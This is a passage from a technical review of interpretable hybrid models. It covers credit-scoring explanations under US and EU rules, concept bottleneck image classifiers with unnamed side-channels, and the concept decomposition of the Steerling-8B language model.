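From January 1, 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's rules extend to those two activities. Seeing the data would help someone find an error, but it would not show which items caused the refusal.

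The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In 2025 it ruled that a person can ask how a company used their data to reach the result. A complex formula alone is not an adequate answer, but the court suggested that showing how different data would have changed the outcome could be enough.

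The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. It also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The rules for high-risk systems of this kind were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements to as late as December 2027, so the start date depends on that amendment. The Act does not require a particular type of model, so a lender may use a hybrid if it can explain the results.

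### Can SHAP supply the reasons?

Kanziga and colleagues apply SHAP only to the trees, which can produce misleading reasons. If a long credit record lowers an applicant's scorecard risk by 0.03 and raises the trees' correction by 0.02, SHAP on the correction would count the record against the applicant, although it lowered the total risk by 0.01. The lender refused the loan because of the total risk, so the explanation has to cover both the scorecard and the trees.

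Suppose the refused applicant has a short credit record and uses a high share of the available credit, and the lender compares this person with an approved applicant who has neither problem.

| Short record | High credit use | Scorecard | Correction | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| No | Yes | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

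The correction appears only when both problems are present, so a SHAP-style calculation on the trees splits it equally, giving each problem 0.025. The same calculation on the hybrid averages each problem's effect over the two orders in which the problems can be added. It gives 0.05 to the short record and 0.08 to the high credit use, which add up to the difference of 0.13. A notice that listed high credit use first and the short record second would fairly explain this refusal.

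Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method of this kind in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). It divides the difference between a refused applicant and an approved reference profile among groups of related inputs. A reference close to the cut-off fits the first of the two official US examples, which compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Standard SHAP usually compares a person with an average over many people, which is closer to the second example's average of all applicants.

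However, the main reason for a low score can change with the comparison group, even when the model and applicant stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had serious recent missed payments and was using 53% of the available credit. When the applicant was compared with a broad group who had narrowly passed, the missed payments were the main reason for the low score. When the comparison was with people who had passed despite payment problems more like the applicant's, the main reason was credit use. Both answers may be defensible under the US rules, so a lender should choose the comparison group in advance and keep to it.

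Interactions cause a more serious problem, because capturing them is much of a corrector's purpose. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short record and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds of default only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently. The Wells Fargo method splits the 4 equally between the short record and high credit use, so each gets 2. A notice with two reasons would therefore list the missed payments and the credit applications.

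Yet correcting either the record or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Listing four reasons would solve the problem here, but real applications can have many more factors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a lender needs to justify splitting joint effects this way when a notice is meant partly to help people find errors and improve their applications. They don't conclude that the method is unlawful.

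Kanziga and colleagues tested the stability of their SHAP rankings by resampling the people in the ML-driven region 500 times. The top two inputs never changed places, and the same five inputs made up the top five in 74% of the samples. This suggests that the average ranking is fairly stable, but they did not retrain the trees or check whether the reasons given for an individual's score were stable.

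SHAP applied to the whole hybrid, with a suitable comparison group, could probably meet the US requirement to name the principal reasons. SHAP on the correction alone is not enough in general. For a European applicant, the lender could also change one input at a time and report which changes would have led to an approval.

But all these methods would work equally well on XGBoost alone, which was about as accurate. The hybrid's remaining advantage is that the lender can switch off the correction and see whether it caused the refusal.

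### Putting the tree terms inside the scorecard

Penalized logistic tree regression (PLTR), which Dumitrescu and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses trees to improve a scorecard without adding a separate corrector. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), the analyst first grows very small trees, each with one or two splits, and turns their branches into yes/no inputs. A one-split tree might produce "credit use is above 60%", and a two-split tree might add "credit use is at or below 60%, and the person has made more than three recent applications". The analyst then fits a logistic regression to the original and new inputs, with a penalty to limit overfitting.

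The four-outcome example from the first section shows the benefit. There, x2 is the more informative input, so PLTR would add a term for cases where x2 is 0 and x1 is 1. Ignoring the penalty, and using ordinary regression because the outcome is a number, the fitted formula would be

10 + 8·x1 + 3·x2 − 6·(1 if x1 is 1 and x2 is 0)

This reproduces all four outcomes and shows that x1 adds 8 when x2 is 1, and 8 − 6 = 2 when x2 is 0. The additive hybrid made the same predictions, but its printed coefficient of 5 was wrong in every case.

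PLTR has no unexplained correction for a ratio like ρ to measure. Kanziga and colleagues nevertheless argue that their design has an advantage over PLTR because it gives ρ for every prediction. Every term in PLTR has its own points, so a lender can find the reasons for a refusal in one table. The lender would still have to decide how to report a term that involves two factors, and the simplest answer is to name both.

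The table can grow to 299 terms with the 23 inputs in the Taiwan data: 23 original terms, 23 from single splits and 253 from pairs. The model is readable only if the penalty removes most of them. PLTR also can't represent an effect that depends on three inputs at once, which deeper trees can. Kanziga and colleagues did not test the two methods against each other or claim that either is more accurate. A lender choosing between them should try PLTR first, because if it comes close to the hybrid's accuracy, there is little reason to accept the hybrid's unreadable correction.

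### Evidence of use by lenders

Kanziga and colleagues mention "widely deployed" hybrid frameworks but do not name a lender that uses one. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Wells Fargo applied for a patent on its researchers' method for choosing reasons. A large bank has therefore worked on explaining complex credit models, but the method applies to any model, and a patent application does not show that the bank uses it in lending decisions.

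## Image classification: human-named concepts plus an unnamed channel

A single pixel in an image, unlike a pendulum's length, has no meaning on its own, so a coefficient for it would tell a reader nothing. A readable image classifier therefore has to turn pixels into features that people have names for. If those features leave something out, a corrector can supply it through a second set of features that have no names, called a side-channel.

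### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into a two-step classifier. The network first estimates a list of concepts, such as "has whiskers" and "has a tail". A second model then predicts the class from those estimates alone. If the second model is linear, a person can read it like a scorecard, in which whiskers add a certain number of points to "cat".

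The bottleneck reduces accuracy on some tasks but not others. On knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used ten clinical features, such as bone spurs, to predict the severity of arthritis. The bottleneck's typical error was 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the bottleneck misclassified 24% of birds when its two steps were trained one at a time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Training the two steps together reduced the bottleneck's error to 19.9%.

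An incomplete list of concepts can reduce accuracy far more. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) classified small pictures of ten kinds of clothing using categories such as "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, and sandals, sneakers and ankle boots are all shoes. Each of the other four kinds has its own category. A classifier that identified every category correctly would still have to guess among three options for six of the ten kinds, so it could be right at most 60% of the time. Their bottleneck reached 57.1%, and an ordinary network reached 92.7%.

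A standard concept bottleneck scored 91.2% on the same pictures, above the limit for concepts passed on as a plain yes or no. It passes on a score instead, such as 0.83 for "tops", and a jointly trained model can use the exact value to distinguish a T-shirt from a shirt. Researchers call this concept leakage. A reader would see only named concepts, but their scores would contain an unnamed channel. Kalampalikis and colleagues prevented leakage in this case by allowing each class to depend only on the concepts relevant to it.

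### Adding a corrector

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) puts the missing information in a separate corrector. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou use a trained network to convert each image into a long list of numbers, its representation. To find a concept such as "stripes", they take 50 pairs of images with and without stripes and fit a flat boundary between the two groups' representations. An image's score for stripes is the position of its representation along the direction perpendicular to that boundary.

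They then fit a linear classifier to the concept scores, freeze it, and fit a second linear predictor to the whole representation so that the sum of the two outputs predicts the class as well as possible. The resulting additive hybrid, PCBM-h, corrects the prediction for every image, while the routing hybrid that Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* sends only some images to a black box.

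| Images | Measure | Concepts only | With corrector | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy | 0.777 | 0.871 | 0.888 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | Accuracy | 0.520 | 0.680 | 0.701 |
| Birds, 200 species | Accuracy | 0.588 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
| Skin lesions | AUC | 0.947 | 0.962 | 0.963 |
| Skin lesions, second collection | AUC | 0.736 | 0.801 | 0.821 |

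These results are now mainly of historical interest because image networks have improved greatly since 2022. The corrector recovered most of the accuracy lost by using concepts. The last gain is uncertain because the hybrid's score varied widely between runs.

Part of the corrector's gain on CIFAR-100 came from making up for a poor list of concepts. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced their 170 concepts with 527 taken from a database of everyday facts, the concepts alone reached an accuracy of 0.600 and the hybrid reached 0.691, so the corrector's contribution fell from 0.160 to 0.091. Better linear models also reduced the corrector's contribution in the forecasting and insurance examples.

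The hybrid's accuracy is also poor evidence that its concepts matter. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, and so is the corrector's output. If f is the representation, C the matrix that turns it into concept scores, w the concept weights and v the corrector's weights, then

total score = w·(Cf) + v·f = (Cᵀw + v)·f

This is a linear classifier on the representation, so for any concept weights, even random ones, some v gives the same total. A fully trained corrector would therefore reach the same accuracy whatever the concept classifier had learned, as the boosted trees did with five different gravity models of taxi trips. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that, as in the earlier hybrids, a concept's net effect may differ from its weight.

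### The Sidechannel Independence Score

To find out how much a hybrid relies on its channel, one can switch the channel off and count how many answers change. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, turn this into a measure. They replace the channel's output with a value that doesn't depend on the image, such as its average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of predictions that stay the same:

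score = share of images for which (answer with the channel) = (answer without it)

A score of 100% means the channel never changes an answer. The same check would have identified the loan refusal caused by the trees in the credit example. Unlike the ratio ρ used there, the score does not change if the analyst predicts repayment instead of default.

The score comes from a sample, so it has a margin of error. Debot and Marra give the example of a score of 60% on 1,000 test images, with a 95% interval of 58% to 62%. That interval is too narrow. They use Hoeffding's inequality, by which the chance of an error of at least ε is no more than 2·exp(−2nε²) for n images. Setting this to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives

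ε = √(ln 40 / 2000) ≈ 0.043

The interval should therefore be about 55.7% to 64.3%. Guaranteeing a margin of 2 points would take about 4,600 images.

A high score can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a hybrid answers "no" for 90% of images, and its concepts are so uninformative that without the channel it always answers "no". The score is 90%, even though the concepts contribute nothing. Also reporting the accuracy without the channel would reveal the problem.

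In Debot and Marra's experiments, models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient. That task was to add two handwritten digits, with the identity of each digit as a concept. As with PIE, nothing in the training objective favours the readable part.

They therefore train the model with a penalty for differences between the probabilities it predicts with and without the channel. On photographs of celebrities, with concepts such as "gray hair", the most accurate linear model trained without the penalty was right 84.94% of the time, and the most accurate one trained with it was right 84.75% of the time. For predicting whether a person looks young, many of the largest weights in the first model belonged to unnamed features, while the largest weights in the second belonged to concepts.

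The size of a weight is weak evidence by itself, because an unnamed feature with a small weight can still have a large output. The penalty compares the predictions directly, so it does not have this weakness. But the small loss of accuracy was measured with one kind of model on one dataset, and linear models lost much more accuracy on the digit task.

### Why a complete list may not be enough

Debot and Marra explain the problem on the digit task with a simpler example. Two concepts, c1 and c2, are each 0 or 1, and the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of them is 1 (the XOR function). The concepts completely determine the answer, but no linear classifier can compute it from them.

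To see why, let the score be b + w1·c1 + w2·c2, with an output of "yes" for any score above zero. The output must be "no" when both concepts are 0, so b can't be positive. It must be "yes" when only one concept is 1, so b + w1 and b + w2 are both positive. Adding these two gives 2b + w1 + w2 > 0, so b + w1 + w2 is greater than −b, which is at least zero. The classifier therefore outputs "yes" when both concepts are 1, but the correct output is "no".

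An unnamed channel can solve this by supplying two extra features, "c1 without c2" and "c2 without c1", which the linear classifier only has to add. The channel then contains only information about the named concepts, but a reader can't tell that from the weights. Seeing that the classifier relies heavily on the channel, they might wrongly conclude that the list of concepts was incomplete.

This is another missing interaction, and as in insurance pricing, the remedy is to add it to the interpretable model. The readable formula c1 + c2 − 2·c1·c2 gives the right answer in all four cases. On the digit task, Debot and Marra took logical rules from decision trees and put them in a rule-based model. The model then achieved nearly perfect accuracy and barely used its unnamed channel.

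The difficulty there also depended on the linear model's output format. The model gave a separate yes/no output for each possible sum, and whether the sum is 7 depends on the combination of digits. A linear model that predicted the sum as a number could use each digit's value as its weight and add the two, without needing rules or an unnamed channel.

### Correcting a concept by hand

A bottleneck also lets a person correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the x-ray, they can change that concept to "absent", and the model recalculates its answer. Koh and colleagues noted in 2020 that a side-channel interferes with such corrections, because nobody can then change one concept in isolation.

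Suppose a model answers "cat" when this score is above zero:

score = 2 × whiskers + channel − 1

In a photograph of a dog, the model mistakes blades of grass for whiskers. The grass also raises the unnamed channel's output to 1.5. A user notices the mistake and sets the whiskers concept to 0.

| Situation | Whiskers | Channel | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Cat |
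| Before, channel off | 1 | 0 | 1 | Cat |
| After the correction | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Cat |
| After, channel off | 0 | 0 | −1 | Not a cat |

The correction fails because the channel still contains the old evidence. The first two rows give the same answer, so this photograph would count as independent of the channel in Debot and Marra's score. A high score therefore does not guarantee that a correction will work, although in their experiments the penalty did make models respond more to corrections.

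Editing the whole model has a similar problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained classifiers on misleading images, such as tables that always appeared with dogs, and tested them on images such as tables without dogs. Setting the weight of "dog" to zero for the class "table", and rescaling the other weights, raised the concept model's average accuracy from 0.656 to 0.750 but the hybrid's only from 0.657 to 0.713, probably because the corrector still used the dogs. But when 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove in a similar test, the gains were almost equal, at 0.099 and 0.094, so the corrector may interfere less than the first test suggests.

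### Separating the channel from the concepts

One possible solution is to keep information about the concepts out of the channel. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of doing this in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*. Two remove correlations between the concepts and the channel but, like orthogonalization, can miss nonlinear relationships. The third penalizes an estimate of the mutual information between them, a measure of dependence that is zero only if they are independent.

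They tested each hybrid by replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones, then with the concepts from a randomly chosen image. They also replaced the channel's output with random values. The table shows the accuracy on the bird photographs.

| Model | Normal use | True concepts | Random concepts | Random channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, no channel | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.02 | – |
| Channel, no separation | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
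| Correlation penalty | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Decorrelating layer | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

The hybrid without separation was nearly as accurate with another bird's concepts as with those of the bird in the image, so it hardly needed the concepts. Correcting the concepts still raised its accuracy to 0.93, so a test of only whether corrections help would have missed this.

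The mutual-information penalty made the concepts matter much more, but it also removed most of the channel's small advantage over the bottleneck. On CIFAR-100, where the only concepts were 20 broad groups of five classes each, the hybrid's accuracy was 0.60 with or without the penalty, compared with 0.11 for the bottleneck. When the hybrid was given the true groups, its accuracy rose to 0.83 with the penalty and 0.72 without it. Here the channel had a clearly separate function, choosing among the five classes in a group.

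The column for true concepts overstates what corrections could achieve. In the standard bird data, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. Correcting the concepts therefore supplies the typical features of the right species, even those hidden in the photograph, which nearly identifies the species. When Zabounidis and colleagues used the original, noisy labels for each photograph, substituting the "true" concepts lowered the bottleneck's accuracy from 0.47 to 0.37.

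Debot and Marra object that separation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a readable prediction. A fully separate channel can still determine the prediction using information that no concept covers, as it does within the groups in CIFAR-100. In the XOR example, separation would remove the information the linear classifier needs, which would lower accuracy.

### Dropping the channel during training

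Kalampalikis and colleagues use a simpler control in their model, CREAM. During training, they switch off the whole channel at random, often about 80% of the time, so the model has to learn to predict from the concepts alone. On the incomplete clothing data, CREAM reached 92.4% with its channel, compared with 57.1% for a version without one.

The concepts' importance is measured with the averaging method behind SHAP, applied to the concepts as one group and the unnamed channel as another. If the concepts reduce the prediction error by 4.5 on average and the channel by 2.5, the concepts' share is 4.5/7, or 64%.

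Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend keeping this share above 50% and treat models that do so as interpretable. A share above 50% means only that the concepts contribute more than the channel on average. On the incomplete clothing data, the concepts' share was 80%, but shuffling the channel's outputs among the images lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points, so at least 35% of the answers changed. T-shirts and shirts have the same concepts, so the channel has to distinguish them, and a high average share doesn't make that decision easier to explain.

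Random dropping makes corrections more effective. On a version of the clothing data with complete concepts, models with a higher concept share gained more accuracy from each correction. But when Debot and Marra tried a similar method on the celebrity photographs, it reduced reliance on the channel less than their own penalty did. This makes sense, because random dropping rewards a model for being accurate without the channel, while the penalty rewards it for giving the same answer with and without the channel.

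### Updating the channel after a correction

CREAM leaves the channel unchanged when a user corrects a concept, so the old evidence can remain. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, update the channel too. For each image, their model estimates how the concept scores and the unnamed features vary together. With one concept and one unnamed feature, the update is

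new channel value = old value + (covariance / variance of the concept) × (change in the concept)

In the cat example, if this ratio is 1.2, changing whiskers from 1 to 0 lowers the channel's value from 1.5 to 0.3. The score falls to −0.7, and the answer changes to "not a cat". The actual model works on the same principle but applies the update to log-odds.

Marcou and colleagues tested the model on images of birds and other animals after removing most of the concepts. The table gives accuracy before any corrections. The "concept embeddings" model stores a list of numbers for each concept instead of a single score, which leaves room for extra information without a separate channel.

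| Data | Concepts kept | Concepts only | Concept embeddings | Updated channel | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 22 of 112 | 49.0% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| Animals | 9 of 85 | 68.4% | 91.9% | 91.8% | 92.5% |

The new model recovers the accuracy lost with the missing concepts, but the model with concept embeddings recovers most of it too, so extra capacity probably explains most of the gain. The new model has a clearer advantage when users correct its concepts. On the bird images, it was more accurate than the embedding model after only a few corrections, which matters because each correction takes a person's time. With all 22 concepts corrected, its accuracy passed 90%, while a linear classifier given only the true concepts reached 84.9%.

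Updating the channel may not be what makes the corrections work. Marcou and colleagues also train the model to predict well when all its concepts are correct. Without this training, a version with 500 unnamed features hardly responded to corrections, even though it still updated its channel. With it, that version responded about as well as one with 20 unnamed features. The update can also be too weak to matter. A concept and an unnamed feature may rise and fall together across many images even though the model estimates little covariance between them for any single image. Correcting the concept then leaves most of the old evidence in the channel.

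## Language models: named concepts plus an unexplained remainder

A language model needs a much longer list of concepts than the image classifiers in the previous section, because it chooses among about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time it adds one to a text, while the classifiers choose among at most 200 classes. Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters from the startup Guide Labs, has 33,732 named concepts, three times as many unnamed ones, and a remainder for whatever the concepts leave out.

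### How Steerling-8B divides its internal state

Before choosing a token, a language model computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. In Steerling-8B, h has 4,096 numbers. The model scores each possible token by multiplying each number in h by its own weight for that token and adding the results. Tokens with higher scores get higher probabilities.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a module that splits h into three parts before the model computes the scores:

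h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from the named concepts. The module estimates how active each concept is, from 0 to 1, multiplies that activation by the concept's list of 4,096 numbers, and adds up the results. It computes the second part, u, in the same way from the unnamed concepts. The remainder, ε, is h − k − u. Guide Labs calls ε the residual, but here the term means the unexplained part of an internal state, not of an observed outcome.

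The names come from a system that extracted topics from millions of documents and merged them into a fixed list. A smaller AI model then marked which concepts appear in each of about 11 billion passages, and Steerling-8B learned to detect them while learning to predict text. The unnamed concepts learn to reproduce the part of h that the correct labels would not account for. They therefore act as a corrector for the named concepts, and ε corrects both.

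### Exact sums and their limits

Each token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits the same way. If W is the list of weights for a token, then

score = k·W + u·W + ε·W

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 2), and the weights for the token "tenant" are (2, 1). The score is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8.

| | Named concept, "rental law" | Unnamed concept | Remainder | Total |
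|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the hidden state | (1, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (3, 2) |
| Part of the score | 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 8 |

The division is exact whatever the concepts are. If the module had learned the wrong numbers for "rental law" and added (−1, 0) instead, the remainder would become (2.5, 0.5). The parts of the score would be −2, 4.5 and 5.5, which still add up to 8. This happens because the model subtracts the concept information from the hidden state and then adds it back, as a diagram of Steerling-8B in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows.

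The division allows exact edits. If a user sets "rental law" to zero and keeps ε fixed, the score for "tenant" falls by exactly 2. The software must not recompute ε after the edit, because the new remainder would cancel the edit.

A named concept's share can also be exact even when the name doesn't cover all the information the concept carries, because concept leakage affects language models as well as image classifiers. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own concept estimates with the correct labels during training. In a test on smaller models, phasing this out early lowered the score for how well concepts matched their names from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale.

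Researchers name the unnamed concepts only after training, by looking at the tokens whose scores each one raises most. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports concepts for British spellings, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. On a measure of coherence, the unnamed concepts mostly scored 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the named ones. A language model rated both groups about equally crisp, but it was given only their top tokens and labels, so its ratings don't show whether a concept becomes active in the right passages.

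Even a perfectly named concept explains only the last step. The division can show that "rental law" added 2 to a score, but the 32 layers that computed how active the concept was remain a black box. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

### Concept contribution

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a score comes from concepts with

concept contribution = (|k·W| + |u·W|) / (|k·W| + |u·W| + |ε·W|)

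and average it over many predictions. In the "tenant" example it is 6.5/8, or 81%. With the wrong numbers for "rental law", it would be 6.5/12, or 54%, so the measure can reveal concepts that fit the hidden state badly.

The next table shows Steerling-8B across its three stages of training. The overlap column measures how strongly the named and unnamed parts are correlated, and lower is better.

| Stage | Concept contribution | Remainder | Overlap | Match with names (1–5) |
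|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | 85.1% | 14.9% | 1.907 | 3.73 |
| Further training on selected data | 87.6% | 12.4% | 1.546 | 3.77 |
| Training to follow instructions | 89.3% | 10.7% | 2.863 | 3.81 |

These percentages combine named and unnamed concepts, so they don't show how much a reader could understand from the original names. Morishige (2026), in *Can You See What's Inside?*, measured the two groups separately for the sentence "Python is a popular programming language". The named concepts accounted for only 7% to 18% at each token, and the unnamed ones for most of the rest. One sentence is very little evidence, but the result is plausible because the unnamed concepts are trained to capture everything the labels miss.

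The named concepts were not always the expected ones. The strongest concept for "popular" was related to "popular" and "famous", and the strongest for "Python" was related to data types in programming.

Concept contribution also rises when the unnamed part of the model is more flexible. Guide Labs compresses the unnamed concepts to save memory. In tests on smaller models, concept contribution was about 80% with compression and 90% without it, although both versions had the same named concepts. The higher figure means that the remainder is smaller, but it doesn't show that named concepts account for more of the prediction.

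Like the ratio ρ in credit scoring, concept contribution can also be a poor guide to individual decisions. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens:

| Token | Named | Unnamed | Remainder | Score | Score without remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "landlord" | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| "tenant" | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 9.3 |

Concept contribution for "landlord" is 90%, yet "landlord" scores higher than "tenant" only because of the remainder. The measure can also change when the output doesn't. If the remainder added another 5 to every token's score, concept contribution for "landlord" would fall to 60%, but all the probabilities would stay the same. Comparing the differences between two tokens' scores would avoid this problem.

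### What happens without the remainder

Guide Labs originally planned to omit ε. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a design in which the model computes its scores from k + u alone, so every prediction must go through a concept.

Madsen and colleagues later tested this choice on models with about 1.5 billion parameters and decided to keep ε. Without the remainder ε, the error in predicting text (validation loss) was higher throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, levelled off near 0.31 instead of 0.36. Random guessing among the four endings would give 0.25, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance. Concept contribution rose to 100%, but only because the formula had no remainder left to count.

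Guide Labs' page for the software package nevertheless describes ε as a "small correction term for reconstruction fidelity". There is some support for this in *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' release announcement, which reports that removing ε from the finished 8-billion-parameter model had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

The two results are compatible because the small models had to learn without ε, while the large one learned with it and lost it only afterwards. Guide Labs had also prepared the large model for this by randomly switching off ε during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later. The remainder may therefore matter more for learning than for the finished model's predictions. One possible reason is that the unnamed part seems to have been set up so that prediction errors could not pass back through it to the rest of the network. Without ε, the network would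 then have lost an important source of feedback as well as some information.

Benchmark scores can also change little when many answers change, since gains and losses can cancel out. Counting the changed answers, as the Sidechannel Independence Score does for image classifiers, would be a better test.

### Does the concepts' share grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues trained a series of smaller models and found that concept contribution rose with training compute. They conclude that it rises towards 100%, but their results only weakly support that limit.

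They fitted two curves to the small models. The first uses only total computation and explains half of the variation between models. It levels off at 100%, but the uncertainty interval for that limit extends down to about 85%. The second uses model size and the amount of training text separately, explains 88% of the variation, and levels off at about 86%. For Steerling-8B, the first curve predicted 91.5% and the second 84.4%. The actual figure before instruction training was 87.6%, about halfway between the two predictions. A larger model might therefore still have a remainder of 10% or more.

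A larger contribution from the concepts doesn't necessarily come with better performance. During Steerling-8B's main training run, the concepts' contribution rose from 62% to 85%, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from their peak. The model learns by filling in hidden tokens, and by the end of the run most of the text was hidden. Madsen and colleagues attribute the fall in scores to hiding too much of the text.

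### The cost in accuracy

The concept module's share of the parameters shrinks as the model grows, because the list of concepts stays the same length. It is about 89% in a network with 10 million parameters but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the module and concluded that it reduces accuracy by a small amount that doesn't change with scale. The evidence for this is reasonable within the range they tested, but extrapolating it is risky. The fitted curves imply that, with unlimited resources, models with concepts would have lower loss than models without them (1.94 compared with 2.66 for the type used in Steerling-8B), and it is hard to see why a restriction would lower loss. The team attributes this to the long concept list, which handicaps the smallest models and so makes the later improvement look steeper.

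The next table compares the full-size model with open models of similar size, using average scores on seven benchmarks before instruction training and on six afterwards.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
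| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of the other models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. After instruction training, it scored 26% below the average of the five models that had results. All of these models are far behind the current leaders.

The models also differ in their data and training, so the gaps don't measure how much interpretability reduces performance. Steerling-8B, for example, was trained on relatively little mathematics and code. A fair test would compare it with an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without concepts.

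### Can users correct the model through its concepts?

If the concepts control the output, changing them should change the text in predictable ways. Madsen and colleagues tested this by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states while the model wrote. A language model then rated the text from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and on its quality. After the main training run, the method scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead scored 0.91 and 1.59, so prompting produced text that expressed the concept less clearly but was of much higher quality.

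The team then trained the model to respond to such changes, which raised the scores to 1.25 and 1.06. Their combined score, an average that penalizes imbalance, was 1.148. Prompting had reached 1.156 on the earlier version, so controlling concepts directly had no clear overall advantage.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to use Steerling-8B's concepts to correct its medical errors. They gave the model 400 short patient cases, of which 144 described a hazard that needed urgent attention. On the cases written by physicians, it missed 85 hazards and detected 47. Switching off 20 concepts associated with the type of hazard corrected 17 of the misses but made 25 of the correct answers wrong. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong.

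The model could hardly do the task to begin with, so this is weaker evidence against the concepts than it appears. Across all 400 cases, the model reported a hazard in 35% of the dangerous cases and 31% of the harmless ones. If it had answered at random and reported a hazard 35% of the time, a second attempt would have corrected about 35% of the misses and spoiled about 65% of the correct answers. The random concepts came close to those rates, correcting 31% and spoiling 62%. The study shows that editing concepts didn't fix a poor classifier, but it provides little evidence about whether edits work on tasks the model can do.

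### Sparse autoencoders and their error terms

A sparse autoencoder divides the hidden state of a model that someone has already trained. It learns a long list of features, each with its own list of numbers, and tries to rebuild each hidden state from a small selection of them. The original model stays frozen. The rebuilt state is only approximate, so

h = features + error

This has the same form as Steerling-8B's equation, and adding the error back also makes the sum exact. Researchers name the features afterwards, as Guide Labs does with its unnamed concepts.

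Madsen and colleagues object that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, so the division is partly arbitrary. They argue that a concept list fixed before training avoids this. But their argument covers only the named concepts, because the unnamed ones have no fixed meaning before training and might well differ in another run.

The error can account for much of the model's ability. In 2024, OpenAI researchers fitted an autoencoder with 16 million features to GPT-4. When they left out the error, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

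Using more features reduces the error but makes the explanation longer. Basu and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on Qwen 2.5 7B, another language model, and it used an average of 1,455 features per token. Steerling-8B uses at most 160 concepts per token after its second stage of training. Changing 20 of the autoencoder's features did not change any of Qwen's hazard decisions. Changing random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak.

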